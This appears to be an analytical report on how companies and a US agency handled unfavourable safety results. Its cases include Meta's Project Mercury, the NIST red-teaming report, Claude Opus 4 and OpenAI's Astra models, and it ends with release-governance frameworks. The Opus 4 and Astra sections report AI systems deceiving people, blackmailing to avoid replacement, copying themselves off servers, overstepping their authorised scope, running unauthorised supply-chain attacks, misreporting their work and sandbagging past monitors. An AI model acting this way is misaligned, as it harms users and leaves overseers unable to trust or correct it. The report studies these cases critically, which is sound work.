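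In Meta's pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief for US school districts that are suing Meta and other social media companies. According to the brief, Meta then halted the project and blamed the result on the "existing media narrative around the company". The brief quotes Meta's internal documents, but the plaintiffs' lawyers chose the quotations, and the quoted passage does not include the size of the improvement.

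Some people inside Meta disagreed. Nick Clegg, a senior executive, asked whether the effect could really be "all due to media conditioning/perception". A researcher wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that if Meta kept bad results quiet and they leaked, it would look like the tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful. At least one senior executive therefore knew of the result, but the public and, according to the plaintiffs, Congress did not.

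Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). In a statement quoted by Legal Reader, he said that the pilot was meant to test whether the design could overcome expectation effects, that it could not, and that "that is the reason this study did not continue". According to Firstpost's *What was Project Mercury that Meta quietly shut down* (2025), Stone said people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it.

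This is a serious objection. A drug trial can give half its patients a dummy pill, but people who stop using Facebook know they have stopped, and choosing them at random does not solve that problem. Much larger experiments before the 2020 US election had the same weakness, and even they found only a small benefit. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for one week, a difference that would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

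But Meta could have checked how much of the pilot result came from participants' expectations. If expectations explained the whole result, participants who had thought Facebook harmless should have felt no better after a week away. Stone's remark suggests that Meta may have made such a comparison, and publishing it would have strengthened his case considerably. It would also help to know whether the researchers wrote down before the pilot what would count as failure, and whether Meta would have stopped the study if people had felt worse without Facebook. The answers might be in the documents, which Meta asked the court to strike from the record, although Stone said it objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal. In March 2026 the plaintiffs filed partially unsealed versions of some Meta exhibits, according to the docket of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of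 California.

The plaintiffs also accuse Meta of lying to the Senate. In December 2020, senators asked whether the company could determine if increased use among teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression or anxiety. Meta answered "No" to both. The pilot is imperfect evidence against that answer because the quoted result covers people in general who stopped use, rather than teenage girls who increased it. A better argument is that the senators asked what Meta was able to determine, and a company that can link survey answers to usage records, as Project Mercury planned to, can calculate a correlation.

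Instead of withholding a study, Meta could publish it and criticise it at the same time, but it did so only when it had no choice. In 2021, after the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked its 2019 surveys of teenagers, the company released the slides with notes on their limitations. Some of the researchers were furious about the notes, and one said they made it sound "like I was just guessing".

### Research on virtual reality

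Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 how the company handled research on its virtual-reality headsets. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) reported that 44% of users in his own surveys had experienced some harm while wearing the headset in the previous three weeks. Among women, 23% reported verbal sexual advances, compared with 9% of men.

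The headline figure sounds worse than it is because it counts rudeness as a harm, and 39% of users reported rudeness. Only about 5% reported another harm but not rudeness. More serious harms were still common enough to worry about, with 14% of users reporting physical sexual advances. Sattizahn does not say in his statement how many people he surveyed or how he chose them.

He alleges that Meta told him to describe the problem as industry-wide and then removed questions about psychological harm from later studies because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. He says that when research in Germany found that adults or others in virtual reality were asking underage children for nude photos and sex acts, Meta demanded that he erase the evidence.

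Savage led research on young people's safety in virtual reality. Savage (2025), in *Statement of Cayce Savage*, told senators that she could not say what percentage of children had been harmed, because Meta would not let her find out. A lawyer reviewed her plans and told her which research she could do. This failure differs from withholding a result, because there was no result to withhold. Her explanation was that if Meta acknowledged that children under the minimum age were using its headsets, US privacy law would require it to remove them, and it would lose users.

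Meta's spokeswoman Dani Lever replied that the accusations rested on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative", and that the company had no blanket ban on research about children under 13. Savage (2025) rejected this reply in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*. But the lack of a blanket ban does not contradict her, because a company can still refuse one study after another. Written instructions would be stronger evidence than either side's recollections, and a letter from Senator Blackburn's office cites some that the whistleblowers supplied. One instruction to researchers was not to ask teenagers questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image.

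Two of Sattizahn's claims bear directly on release decisions. He says Meta's leaders told him they would open Horizon Worlds, a virtual-reality app, to people on phones and computers without any safety research, to "boost user engagement". If so, they knew the evidence was missing and released the product anyway. He also says Meta's law enforcement team investigated how the company's smart glasses were used in the New Orleans attack of New Year 2025, but internal restrictions kept the team from sharing what it learned with the people designing future products. This would be the most damaging kind of withholding, in which the people making the decisions don't get the result. Sattizahn left Meta in 2024, before the attack, so he must have learned of the investigation from someone else.

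### The chatbot that Meta did not launch

The third Meta case does concern AI. New Mexico sued Meta in 2023 over its failure to protect children, and at the trial in February 2026 the state presented Meta's internal tests of a chatbot. Axios reported the results in *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). Meta says it decided not to launch the product because of the tests.

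If that is right, the case shows good practice. Staff tested the product before release, and the people deciding held it back after seeing a bad result. Meta's silence would also be fairly easy to defend, because no member of the public had to decide whether to use the product.

Meta did release other chatbots, though. Internal documents in the same case indicate that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved letting minors use AI companions despite warnings from safety staff that the companions were capable of sexual interactions, according to *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, a Reuters story carried by LexisNexis. In January 2026, days before the trial, Meta said it would block teenagers from its AI characters until it had built a new version, Communicate reports. They could still use its main AI assistant.

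Both accounts can be true, since a company can hold back one chatbot and release another. If the unreleased product used the same model and filters as the companions, its test results were also a warning about a service that teenagers were already using, and cancelling the launch did not address that. Meta's answer is much stronger if the model and filters were different. Test records with dates and model versions would show whether they were the same.

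The verdict does not help much with this question, because the case focused on sexual predators on Meta's sites and jurors could have reached the same verdict without considering the chatbot tests. On 24 March 2026 the jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law, on accusations that it hid what it knew about child sexual exploitation and effects on children's mental health (Associated Press, *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law*, 2026). *Landmark Verdicts Could Unleash New Legal Playbook Over Social Media Harms* (Lima-Strong, 2026) reports that the jury applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, so the $375 million total amounts to 75,000 violations. Meta said it would appeal. Its lawyers had argued that the company does disclose risks (Fortune, 2026).

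### The government's 139 findings

The US government has also left results unpublished. In October 2024, participants in a red-teaming exercise run with NIST, the US standards agency, found 139 ways to make AI systems misbehave. The organisers finished a report, but it was never published. WIRED, a technology magazine, revealed this in 2025.

The Decoder reports that several people familiar with the matter told WIRED the findings stayed private to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing similar studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. NIST and its parent, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment, so the explanation depends on unnamed sources.

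If those sources are right, officials first withheld the report because they expected trouble, before anyone in the new administration had objected. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 then called for the same kind of red-teaming. It also called for NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its guidance on AI risk, which may have made officials nervous about a report written under the old guidance, though that is a guess.

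The number 139 is weak evidence of how dangerous the systems were. It could include a hundred variations on one trick, and it doesn't show how serious the failures were or how many attempts it took to find them. The unpublished report would have allowed readers to judge the danger.

The organisers could have handled any sensitive findings in the way planned for an earlier exercise. After a public red-teaming event in 2023, the White House (2023) announced that the event's organisers would first give the data to the AI companies to improve their models, with a full report to follow. They also hoped to give approved researchers access to the data.

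### Good and bad reasons for silence

The best reason for not publishing a result is that it would help an attacker. Even then, a developer can keep the dangerous details private and report that a weakness exists, how serious it is and whether its fix worked. Some of the 139 findings may have justified withholding details in this way, but a pilot study of people's moods after a week without Facebook did not.

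Flawed tests are a harder case. Publishing a bad study can mislead people, and Meta may be right that Project Mercury was flawed. But every study has flaws, and a company tends to notice them when it dislikes the result. Discarding only the unwelcome studies would distort the published record, much as the missing antidepressant trials did. One remedy is to settle disputes about method beforehand. The Center for Open Science describes a pilot with Meta's data in which outside academics submit their question and method for peer review before seeing any outcomes. Once reviewers accept the plan, the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are. Under that arrangement, someone would have had to raise the problem of expectations before the data came in.

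Protecting trade secrets can justify withholding how a model was trained or how its filters work, but it rarely justifies withholding a test score. A competitor could copy almost nothing from a result such as "The model helped with 5% of dangerous requests." Publishing that result may well drive away customers, but commercial embarrassment is not a trade secret. Political embarrassment is an even worse excuse for a government agency, because its job is to inform the public.

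Concern about legal liability seems to explain much of what the whistleblowers describe. Sattizahn (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, describes lawyers ending studies because it was "risky" for Meta to have the data. Lawyers have a proper role in checking that a report protects participants and does not claim more than the data support, but they should not stop research because the answer might be inconvenient.

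New Mexico used Meta's chatbot tests against the company, even though Meta says it acted on them. If a company's own tests become the best evidence against it, while a company that never tests has no such documents to hand over, managers will learn to test less. Courts and legislators can reduce this incentive by treating a failure to test at least as harshly as a bad result that the company acted on. Keeping all bad results secret would also reduce it, but users could not then learn about risks the company had chosen to accept.

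All four reasons concern what might happen if outsiders learned of a result. None applies to the people who decide on a release, who are not attackers or competitors and who need to weigh the company's legal risk. In Amazon's framework, for instance, the company's lawyers are among those who receive a critical result. The people deciding may not need every detail, such as the recipe for a pathogen or the name of a child who complained, but they do need to know what the testers found.

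A decision-maker can still use a result from a test that may be flawed by allowing for the possible flaw. In the worked example, a model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and a sound test fails 60% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. After one failure, the chance that the model is unsafe rises to 60%. If there is an even chance that the test is worthless and fails 35% of models of either kind, an unsafe model fails with probability 0.475 and a safe one with probability 0.225. The chance that the model is unsafe then rises to about 35%. The doubt about the test makes the failure much weaker evidence, but the risk is still well above the 20% that a board would assume if nobody had told it about the failure.

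## Claude Opus 4, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra: when unfavourable results changed a release

Meta's decision not to launch its chatbot became public because New Mexico sued the company. Anthropic and OpenAI have announced some of their decisions to repair, restrict or abandon a model after unfavourable results. OpenAI has also released GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated at its highest level of hacking risk.

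### An early version of Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which had earlier tested GPT-4o for scheming, to examine an early snapshot. According to Apollo's summary, reproduced in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the snapshot engaged in more strategic deception than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and it sometimes kept up a deception when questioned about it. In some tests it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself or tried to write self-propagating worms. Apollo thought that these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Apollo still advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot publicly or internally.

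Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It attributed most of the problem to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful system prompts (standing instructions). For example, when a system prompt told early versions to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, they placed simulated orders for fentanyl and stolen identities. While investigating, staff discovered that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They restored it and made several other changes to training. In one set of tests, which included an app selling sham medical products, early snapshots complied almost every time. The final model complied much less often, at the same rate as earlier Claude models.

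Apollo's tests were artificial. Most included an instruction to pursue a goal "at any cost", and some used toy company names such as "SocialMedia Co." Anthropic accepted that this made the absolute level of risk uncertain, but called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning". That was the right response, because artificial test conditions cannot easily explain why one model schemes much more than another.

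The system card has no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Anthropic relied instead on similar scenarios in its own automated audit, and believed that the final model behaved roughly like other models already in use. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) has an appendix on an Apollo evaluation, so Apollo may have done further work on the model. But readers of the card in May had only Anthropic's assurance that the repair would have satisfied Apollo.

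An outside retest would have been worth more than another internal one, because staff who repair a model tend to use scenarios like the ones they test it with. Suppose it is equally likely that the repair works generally or only on familiar scenarios. A general repair passes the internal audit 95% of the time and a narrow one 80%, so a pass raises the chance of a general repair only from 50% to 54%. If a general repair passes the outside test 90% of the time and a narrow one 30%, a second pass raises the chance to 78%. (The figures are invented, and they treat the two tests as independent.)

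*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a comment calling it strange to hire Apollo, receive such a warning and not bring Apollo back for the final tests. The same comment calls companies that disclose neither risks nor safeguards far worse. Both points seem right. Anthropic published its full safety report at launch, when Google and OpenAI were facing criticism for late or missing ones (Fortune, 2025).

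Anthropic did not fix every unfavourable result in Opus 4. In a test where a fictional company planned to replace the model, Opus 4 threatened to reveal an engineer's affair in 84% of runs, even when emails stated that the replacement shared its values. The test's designers had left it no option except blackmail or accepting replacement. The model also generally continued copying itself off Anthropic's servers once it believed it had started. Anthropic added training against this very late, so the final model still largely behaved this way. The company judged that none of this was a major new risk, partly because the behaviour was overt and rare outside extreme scenarios. It published these results as well as the one it had fixed.

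Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its danger threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so it released the model under its stricter "ASL-3" protections as a precaution. These protections blocked every harmful response when staff repeated the biology-related prompts.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the limits of a guest list

A developer can also limit a model's release to a chosen group. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in April on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a "small, weakly defended network", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

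By June, access had expanded to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Before that expansion, members of a Discord group had reportedly found the model by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access. A personal blog is weak evidence for such details, but the episode would not be surprising. If each of 150 organisations has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%. With ten organisations, it would be about 10%.

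A leak to a few hobbyists is still much less dangerous than offering the model to everyone, and the developer can cut off access once it notices. A restricted release also gives the chosen organisations time to fix flaws in their software before attackers have a similar tool. How much time they get depends partly on competitors. Infosecurity Magazine describes OpenAI's two Astra models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, as far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. The size of the gap is uncertain because the magazine compares results from different simulated networks, but OpenAI released the first of those models only five months after AISI tested Mythos.

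### GPT-6.1 Astra and its two failings

On 28 September 2026, the day before its developer conference, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as telling The Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", or in how it told users about its work.

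GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes started work without asking the user's permission and tried to use outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. It also did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. On alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what people want, it did worse than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it from becoming lazy when it meets an obstacle. OpenAI wants both, Jain said, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. The fullest version of these remarks is in reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the interview.

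In a hypothetical example, an AI agent meets 1,000 obstacles: 900 ordinary difficulties and 100 limits it should respect. A cautious version gets past 50% of the difficulties and breaks 2% of the limits. A persistent version gets past 90% and breaks 15%. The persistent version solves 360 more problems and breaks 13 more limits, so it does more good overall only if the average violation does less harm than solving about 28 problems does good. An unwanted calendar entry might be that minor, but an attack on another company's software would not be.

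This trade-off explains overstepping much better than it explains inaccurate reporting, because a model can work hard and still report accurately what it did. Inaccurate reports also make overstepping worse, because a user who doesn't know that the model used an outside service cannot undo the damage.

The shelving of Astra was separate from OpenAI's pause in training that month. OpenAI paused training after an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training reached a public chatbot although OpenAI had meant it to work offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a model other than Astra was responsible.

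InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that, rather than discarding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI expected to train its base further for later GPT-6 models and to study what caused its failings. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

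The second failing may have persisted. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, "but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Omitting an obstacle is less serious than inventing a completed task, but it is the same kind of failure. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra was more truthful than the shelved version. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes good alignment scores less reassuring.

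OpenAI now lets its customers decide, in part, how persistent its model is. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI tells developers that GPT-6.2 Astra may stop for confirmation when a user's intention is unclear. It suggests instructing the model to proceed on reasonable, reversible assumptions and to check with the user before doing anything destructive or irreversible. This division is sensible, provided the model can tell which actions are reversible.

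### GPT-6 Astra, released at the Critical level

OpenAI slowed the release of Astra over cyber concerns. In July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed a breach by AI agents, and OpenAI later confirmed that the breach had come from one of its own security evaluations. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in Astra. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically for this reason.

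Testing did not rule out the danger, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with a Critical rating. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can discover security flaws that nobody knew about and work out how to attack through them, even where a system has strong defences. It needs suitable tools and access for this, but no human direction along the way.

OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest hacking capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version could review code for security flaws but refused to create exploits. Business customers had to switch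 the model on themselves, according to Fast Company Middle East. OpenAI also monitored outside customers' use of the model for unauthorised behaviour whenever the model used tools.

OpenAI called Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that less serious flags were almost exactly as common as before. It attributes this to OpenAI training away particular bad behaviours without fixing their underlying cause. The pattern fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, since a developer would naturally work hardest on the most serious misbehaviour.

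AISI reached a less favourable result with a different test. Before the public release, it gave Astra a security task in a simulation, and it published its findings on 28 September. Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

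AISI had switched off the classifiers, the filters meant to block such attacks, and the test involved no real system. Astra may have noticed that the environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result. AISI considered this possibility the main limitation, but thought the model could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

Because the original instructions were arguably ambiguous, AISI rewrote them to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

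The LessWrong post gives an AISI figure of up to 12% for runs with ambiguous scope. This figure may come from different tests or a different way of counting, so it should not replace the 29.2% or be averaged with it.

These findings and OpenAI's could both be true, since Astra might overstep less often than Sol in ordinary coding but more often in a security exercise where attacking would help. But OpenAI's general claim about scope needed that qualification. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the security company Socket complained that OpenAI left the unfavourable outside findings out of its launch announcement. OpenAI did not withhold them from the public, because the accompanying system card described them, but anyone who read only the announcement got a selective account.

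### An override or adequate safeguards?

On the favourable reading, OpenAI used its safety framework as intended. It found a dangerous capability, delayed the release, strengthened its safeguards and kept the most dangerous functions from the public. A Critical rating describes what the model can do, and a version with safeguards may be acceptably safe even though the model without them is not. AISI switched off some of the safeguards, so its figures do not measure the risk from the product customers received.

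On the unfavourable reading, OpenAI knew that Astra was more capable of serious attacks, and more likely to carry them out without permission in at least one realistic test, and released it anyway. The company judged its own safeguards adequate. It also admitted that its monitors had become less reliable. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade them, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI replied that Astra did this under instruction and was less likely than Sol to break rules overall.

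The capability rating led to restrictions, so it would be unfair to say the release overrode that rating unless the restrictions were clearly inadequate. The release seems closer to overriding the finding about unauthorised attacks, which OpenAI did at least disclose, because a filter limits the damage from that tendency without removing the tendency.

The safeguards would have to stop about 78% of the attacks to bring Astra's rate down from 29.2% to 6.3%, Sol's rate without safeguards. If they stopped 99%, about one run in 340 would still include a completed attack. Most customers' tasks look nothing like AISI's, so these figures don't predict how often attacks would happen in real use. Repeating AISI's test with every safeguard switched on would be much more informative, and the safety cases that OpenAI described in November would be a natural place to report the results.

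Later evidence supports OpenAI's Critical rating. On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route in. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had again disabled the models' safeguards. No security staff were responding to attacks, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even with these caveats, the case for releasing Astra depends almost entirely on its safeguards.

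### Why the visible cases are selected

The Opus 4 case is the best documented. Anthropic published advice from Apollo, an outside evaluator, against deploying an early snapshot of the model. It also described its own training mistake and admitted that it had no results from the same tests on the final model. It is less clear how much difference Apollo's advice made, because Anthropic had already noticed the problem and early snapshots usually get more training anyway. The case would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had said whether it had planned to deploy that snapshot internally.

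The public evidence on GPT-6.1 Astra is mainly Jain's interview. OpenAI named two failings, which is more useful than a general appeal to safety, but the press accounts give no scores or threshold. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far the model fell short, or why GPT-6 Astra met the standard despite AISI's findings.

Abandoning a planned launch is still costly, which makes it better evidence of restraint than a promise. The cost was limited here because OpenAI could reuse the model's base and had a successor on sale within two months. Earlier in September, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had joined calls for slower AI development and stronger safety measures, Rai reports. Shelving a model made OpenAI's support for those calls more credible, so the announcement may also have benefited the company. This doesn't mean Jain's reasons were false, since a company can have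 good reasons for a decision and also benefit from announcing it.

Outsiders usually learn that a model was held back only if the company chooses to tell them, and they hear the reasons it chooses to give. Suppose two developers each find serious problems in ten models. One holds back three and announces all three, while the other holds back eight and announces none. The first will look more cautious, although it released seven of the models and the other released two. Counting these announcements is therefore a poor way to compare companies, because it leaves out how many problems each one found.

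Developers could list every version that reached final review, with its unfavourable results and what happened next. OpenAI's list would include GPT-6.1 Astra alongside any version that was released despite similar failings.

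## Company release rules and who can override them

Under OpenAI's published rules, Sam Altman could have released GPT-6.1 Astra or held back GPT-6 Astra regardless of what the company's safety advisers recommended, and only the board could have reversed him. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have safety frameworks for release decisions. All three companies ask for similar evidence, but they differ on who approves a release and what happens if a competitor releases a model first.

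The OpenAI entries in this table come from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025. Anthropic replaced version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, so its entries marked "v2" describe the older rules. The Google DeepMind entries describe its 2025 framework, which may also have changed.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evidence must exist before release? | A report on capabilities, and one on safeguards if the model reaches "High" | Similar reports (v2); Risk Reports (v3) | A safety case, if the model reaches a "critical capability level" |
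| Who prepares it? | Company staff | Company staff | Company staff |
| Who approves the release? | The chief executive or a person he designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (v2) | A corporate governance body |
| Who can overrule a negative recommendation? | The chief executive or his designate; the board can reverse the decision | The same two officials (v2) | Not specified |
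| Does the company record or publish an overruling? | It records the advisers' recommendation internally but need not publish it | The decision and reports go to the board (v2) | Not specified |
| What if a competitor releases first? | It may lower its safeguards, on conditions | It may carry on without pausing if it lacks a significant lead (v3) | Its own compliance may depend on what others do |

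### OpenAI's advisers have no veto

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated release with a plausible chance of crossing a danger threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already deals with the risk. Staff first decide which scores would suggest that the model has crossed a threshold, then run automated tests on a version that almost never refuses requests. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The group can rule that the model is below or above the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation.

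A model at the High level also needs a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each one, it must identify the safeguards and cover how well they work, how much risk remains and any notable limits of the evidence. The group then recommends release, more tests or stronger safeguards.

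When a report matches every danger to a safeguard, readers can easily spot some omissions. The rules are less effective for cases near the limits of what they cover. They cover a minor update if it brings an unexpectedly large increase in capabilities, but staff must test the update to find that out. The framework's main categories are biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement, so it would not have required a test for flattery before the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

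The advisers also depend on the person they advise. The chief executive or his designate appoints the group's members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and chooses the chair. He makes all final decisions and can make them without the group's participation, because OpenAI did not want the group to be able to "filibuster". The worry is reasonable, since advisers could block a launch indefinitely by never finishing a review, but a deadline would prevent this without letting the chief executive skip their advice.

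OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, with some limits on highly sensitive information. For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish the scope of testing, the results in each category and its reasons for going ahead. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish the group's recommendation or to disclose when the chief executive rejects it. If the group opposed a release and he approved it anyway, OpenAI could follow every rule and still publish a system card that suggests everyone agreed. Adding a line to each card stating what the group recommended would fix this.

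The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a release decision. These powers are a real check, but the committee has to hear of a dispute in time to use them. The framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" but does not require the company to tell it about each rejected recommendation. The directors had heard of the India test only informally. The board's power would be much more useful if the company automatically notified the committee before launch whenever the chief executive overruled his advisers.

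It is also unclear who now prepares the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The framework doesn't assign its two reports to any particular team, so OpenAI could disband the group with the most experience of this work without breaking its own rules.

### The missing standard for Critical models

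Version 2 of OpenAI's framework did not specify the safeguards required for a model at the Critical level. If a model reached that level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before that happened.

In August 2026, when Astra was close to the threshold, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that the model met the Critical threshold for hacking and covered the safeguards this required. The release began two days later.

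Whether this broke the rule depends on how strictly one reads it. The framework required OpenAI to specify a standard, which a blog post can do. OpenAI had also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, held back its largest planned training run and suspended a significant number of research projects related to Astra. These steps did not halt all further development, though for most of August the company had said only that Astra might be at the Critical level.

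The bigger problem is that OpenAI decided which safeguards a Critical model needed when it already had one and was about to launch it. This gave OpenAI an incentive to choose a standard that Astra could meet. The safeguards may still have been adequate, but a standard written in 2025 would have been better evidence that they were.

OpenAI was still using the framework's thresholds in November. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for hacking and High for biology and chemistry, and called the model its first public release rated High for AI self-improvement, according to thezvi.

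### A written justification and a review at every stage

OpenAI adopted a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026, partly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its threshold for serious harm is lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

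These rules require OpenAI to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. Suppose OpenAI accepts a model's knowledge of pathogens because a filter blocks dangerous questions. If engineers later weaken the filter, anyone with the document can see that the original reason for approval no longer applies. OpenAI commits to publishing details of its assessments, but these may not include the full justification. The rules rely on the Preparedness Framework for who decides, so the chief executive still makes the final decision on what is acceptable.

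In its post of 18 November, OpenAI described reviews that a model must pass before each new stage, including use by employees. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, employee use needs its own review because models at that stage can have access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. OpenAI now wants more evidence during training, which it expects to slow releases but give it more confidence in them.

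A review at each stage gives staff several chances to catch a problem, and stopping a model early costs the company less than cancelling its launch. However, OpenAI wrote only that decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, under the board committee's oversight. That wording would allow a model to advance without the group reviewing it.

### Anthropic and the promise to pause

OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy. Version 2 of that policy, from October 2024, differed mainly in requiring two people to approve a release, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision and the supporting reports to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The directors therefore received the evidence without having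 to ask for it, but the release did not need their approval.

Staff could report possible breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and could take complaints about the officer to the board. OpenAI also lets any employee raise concerns about a breach and promises to investigate them. These channels help most when the rules are precise, because an employee can show that a required report is missing much more easily than that a chief executive misjudged an "acceptable" risk.

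Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It is built around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the risks from Anthropic's models. Anthropic had published a pilot risk report in 2025. A Risk Report can identify dangers that a test of a single model misses, such as those from several models working together, but it can inform a release decision only if Anthropic finishes or updates it before the release.

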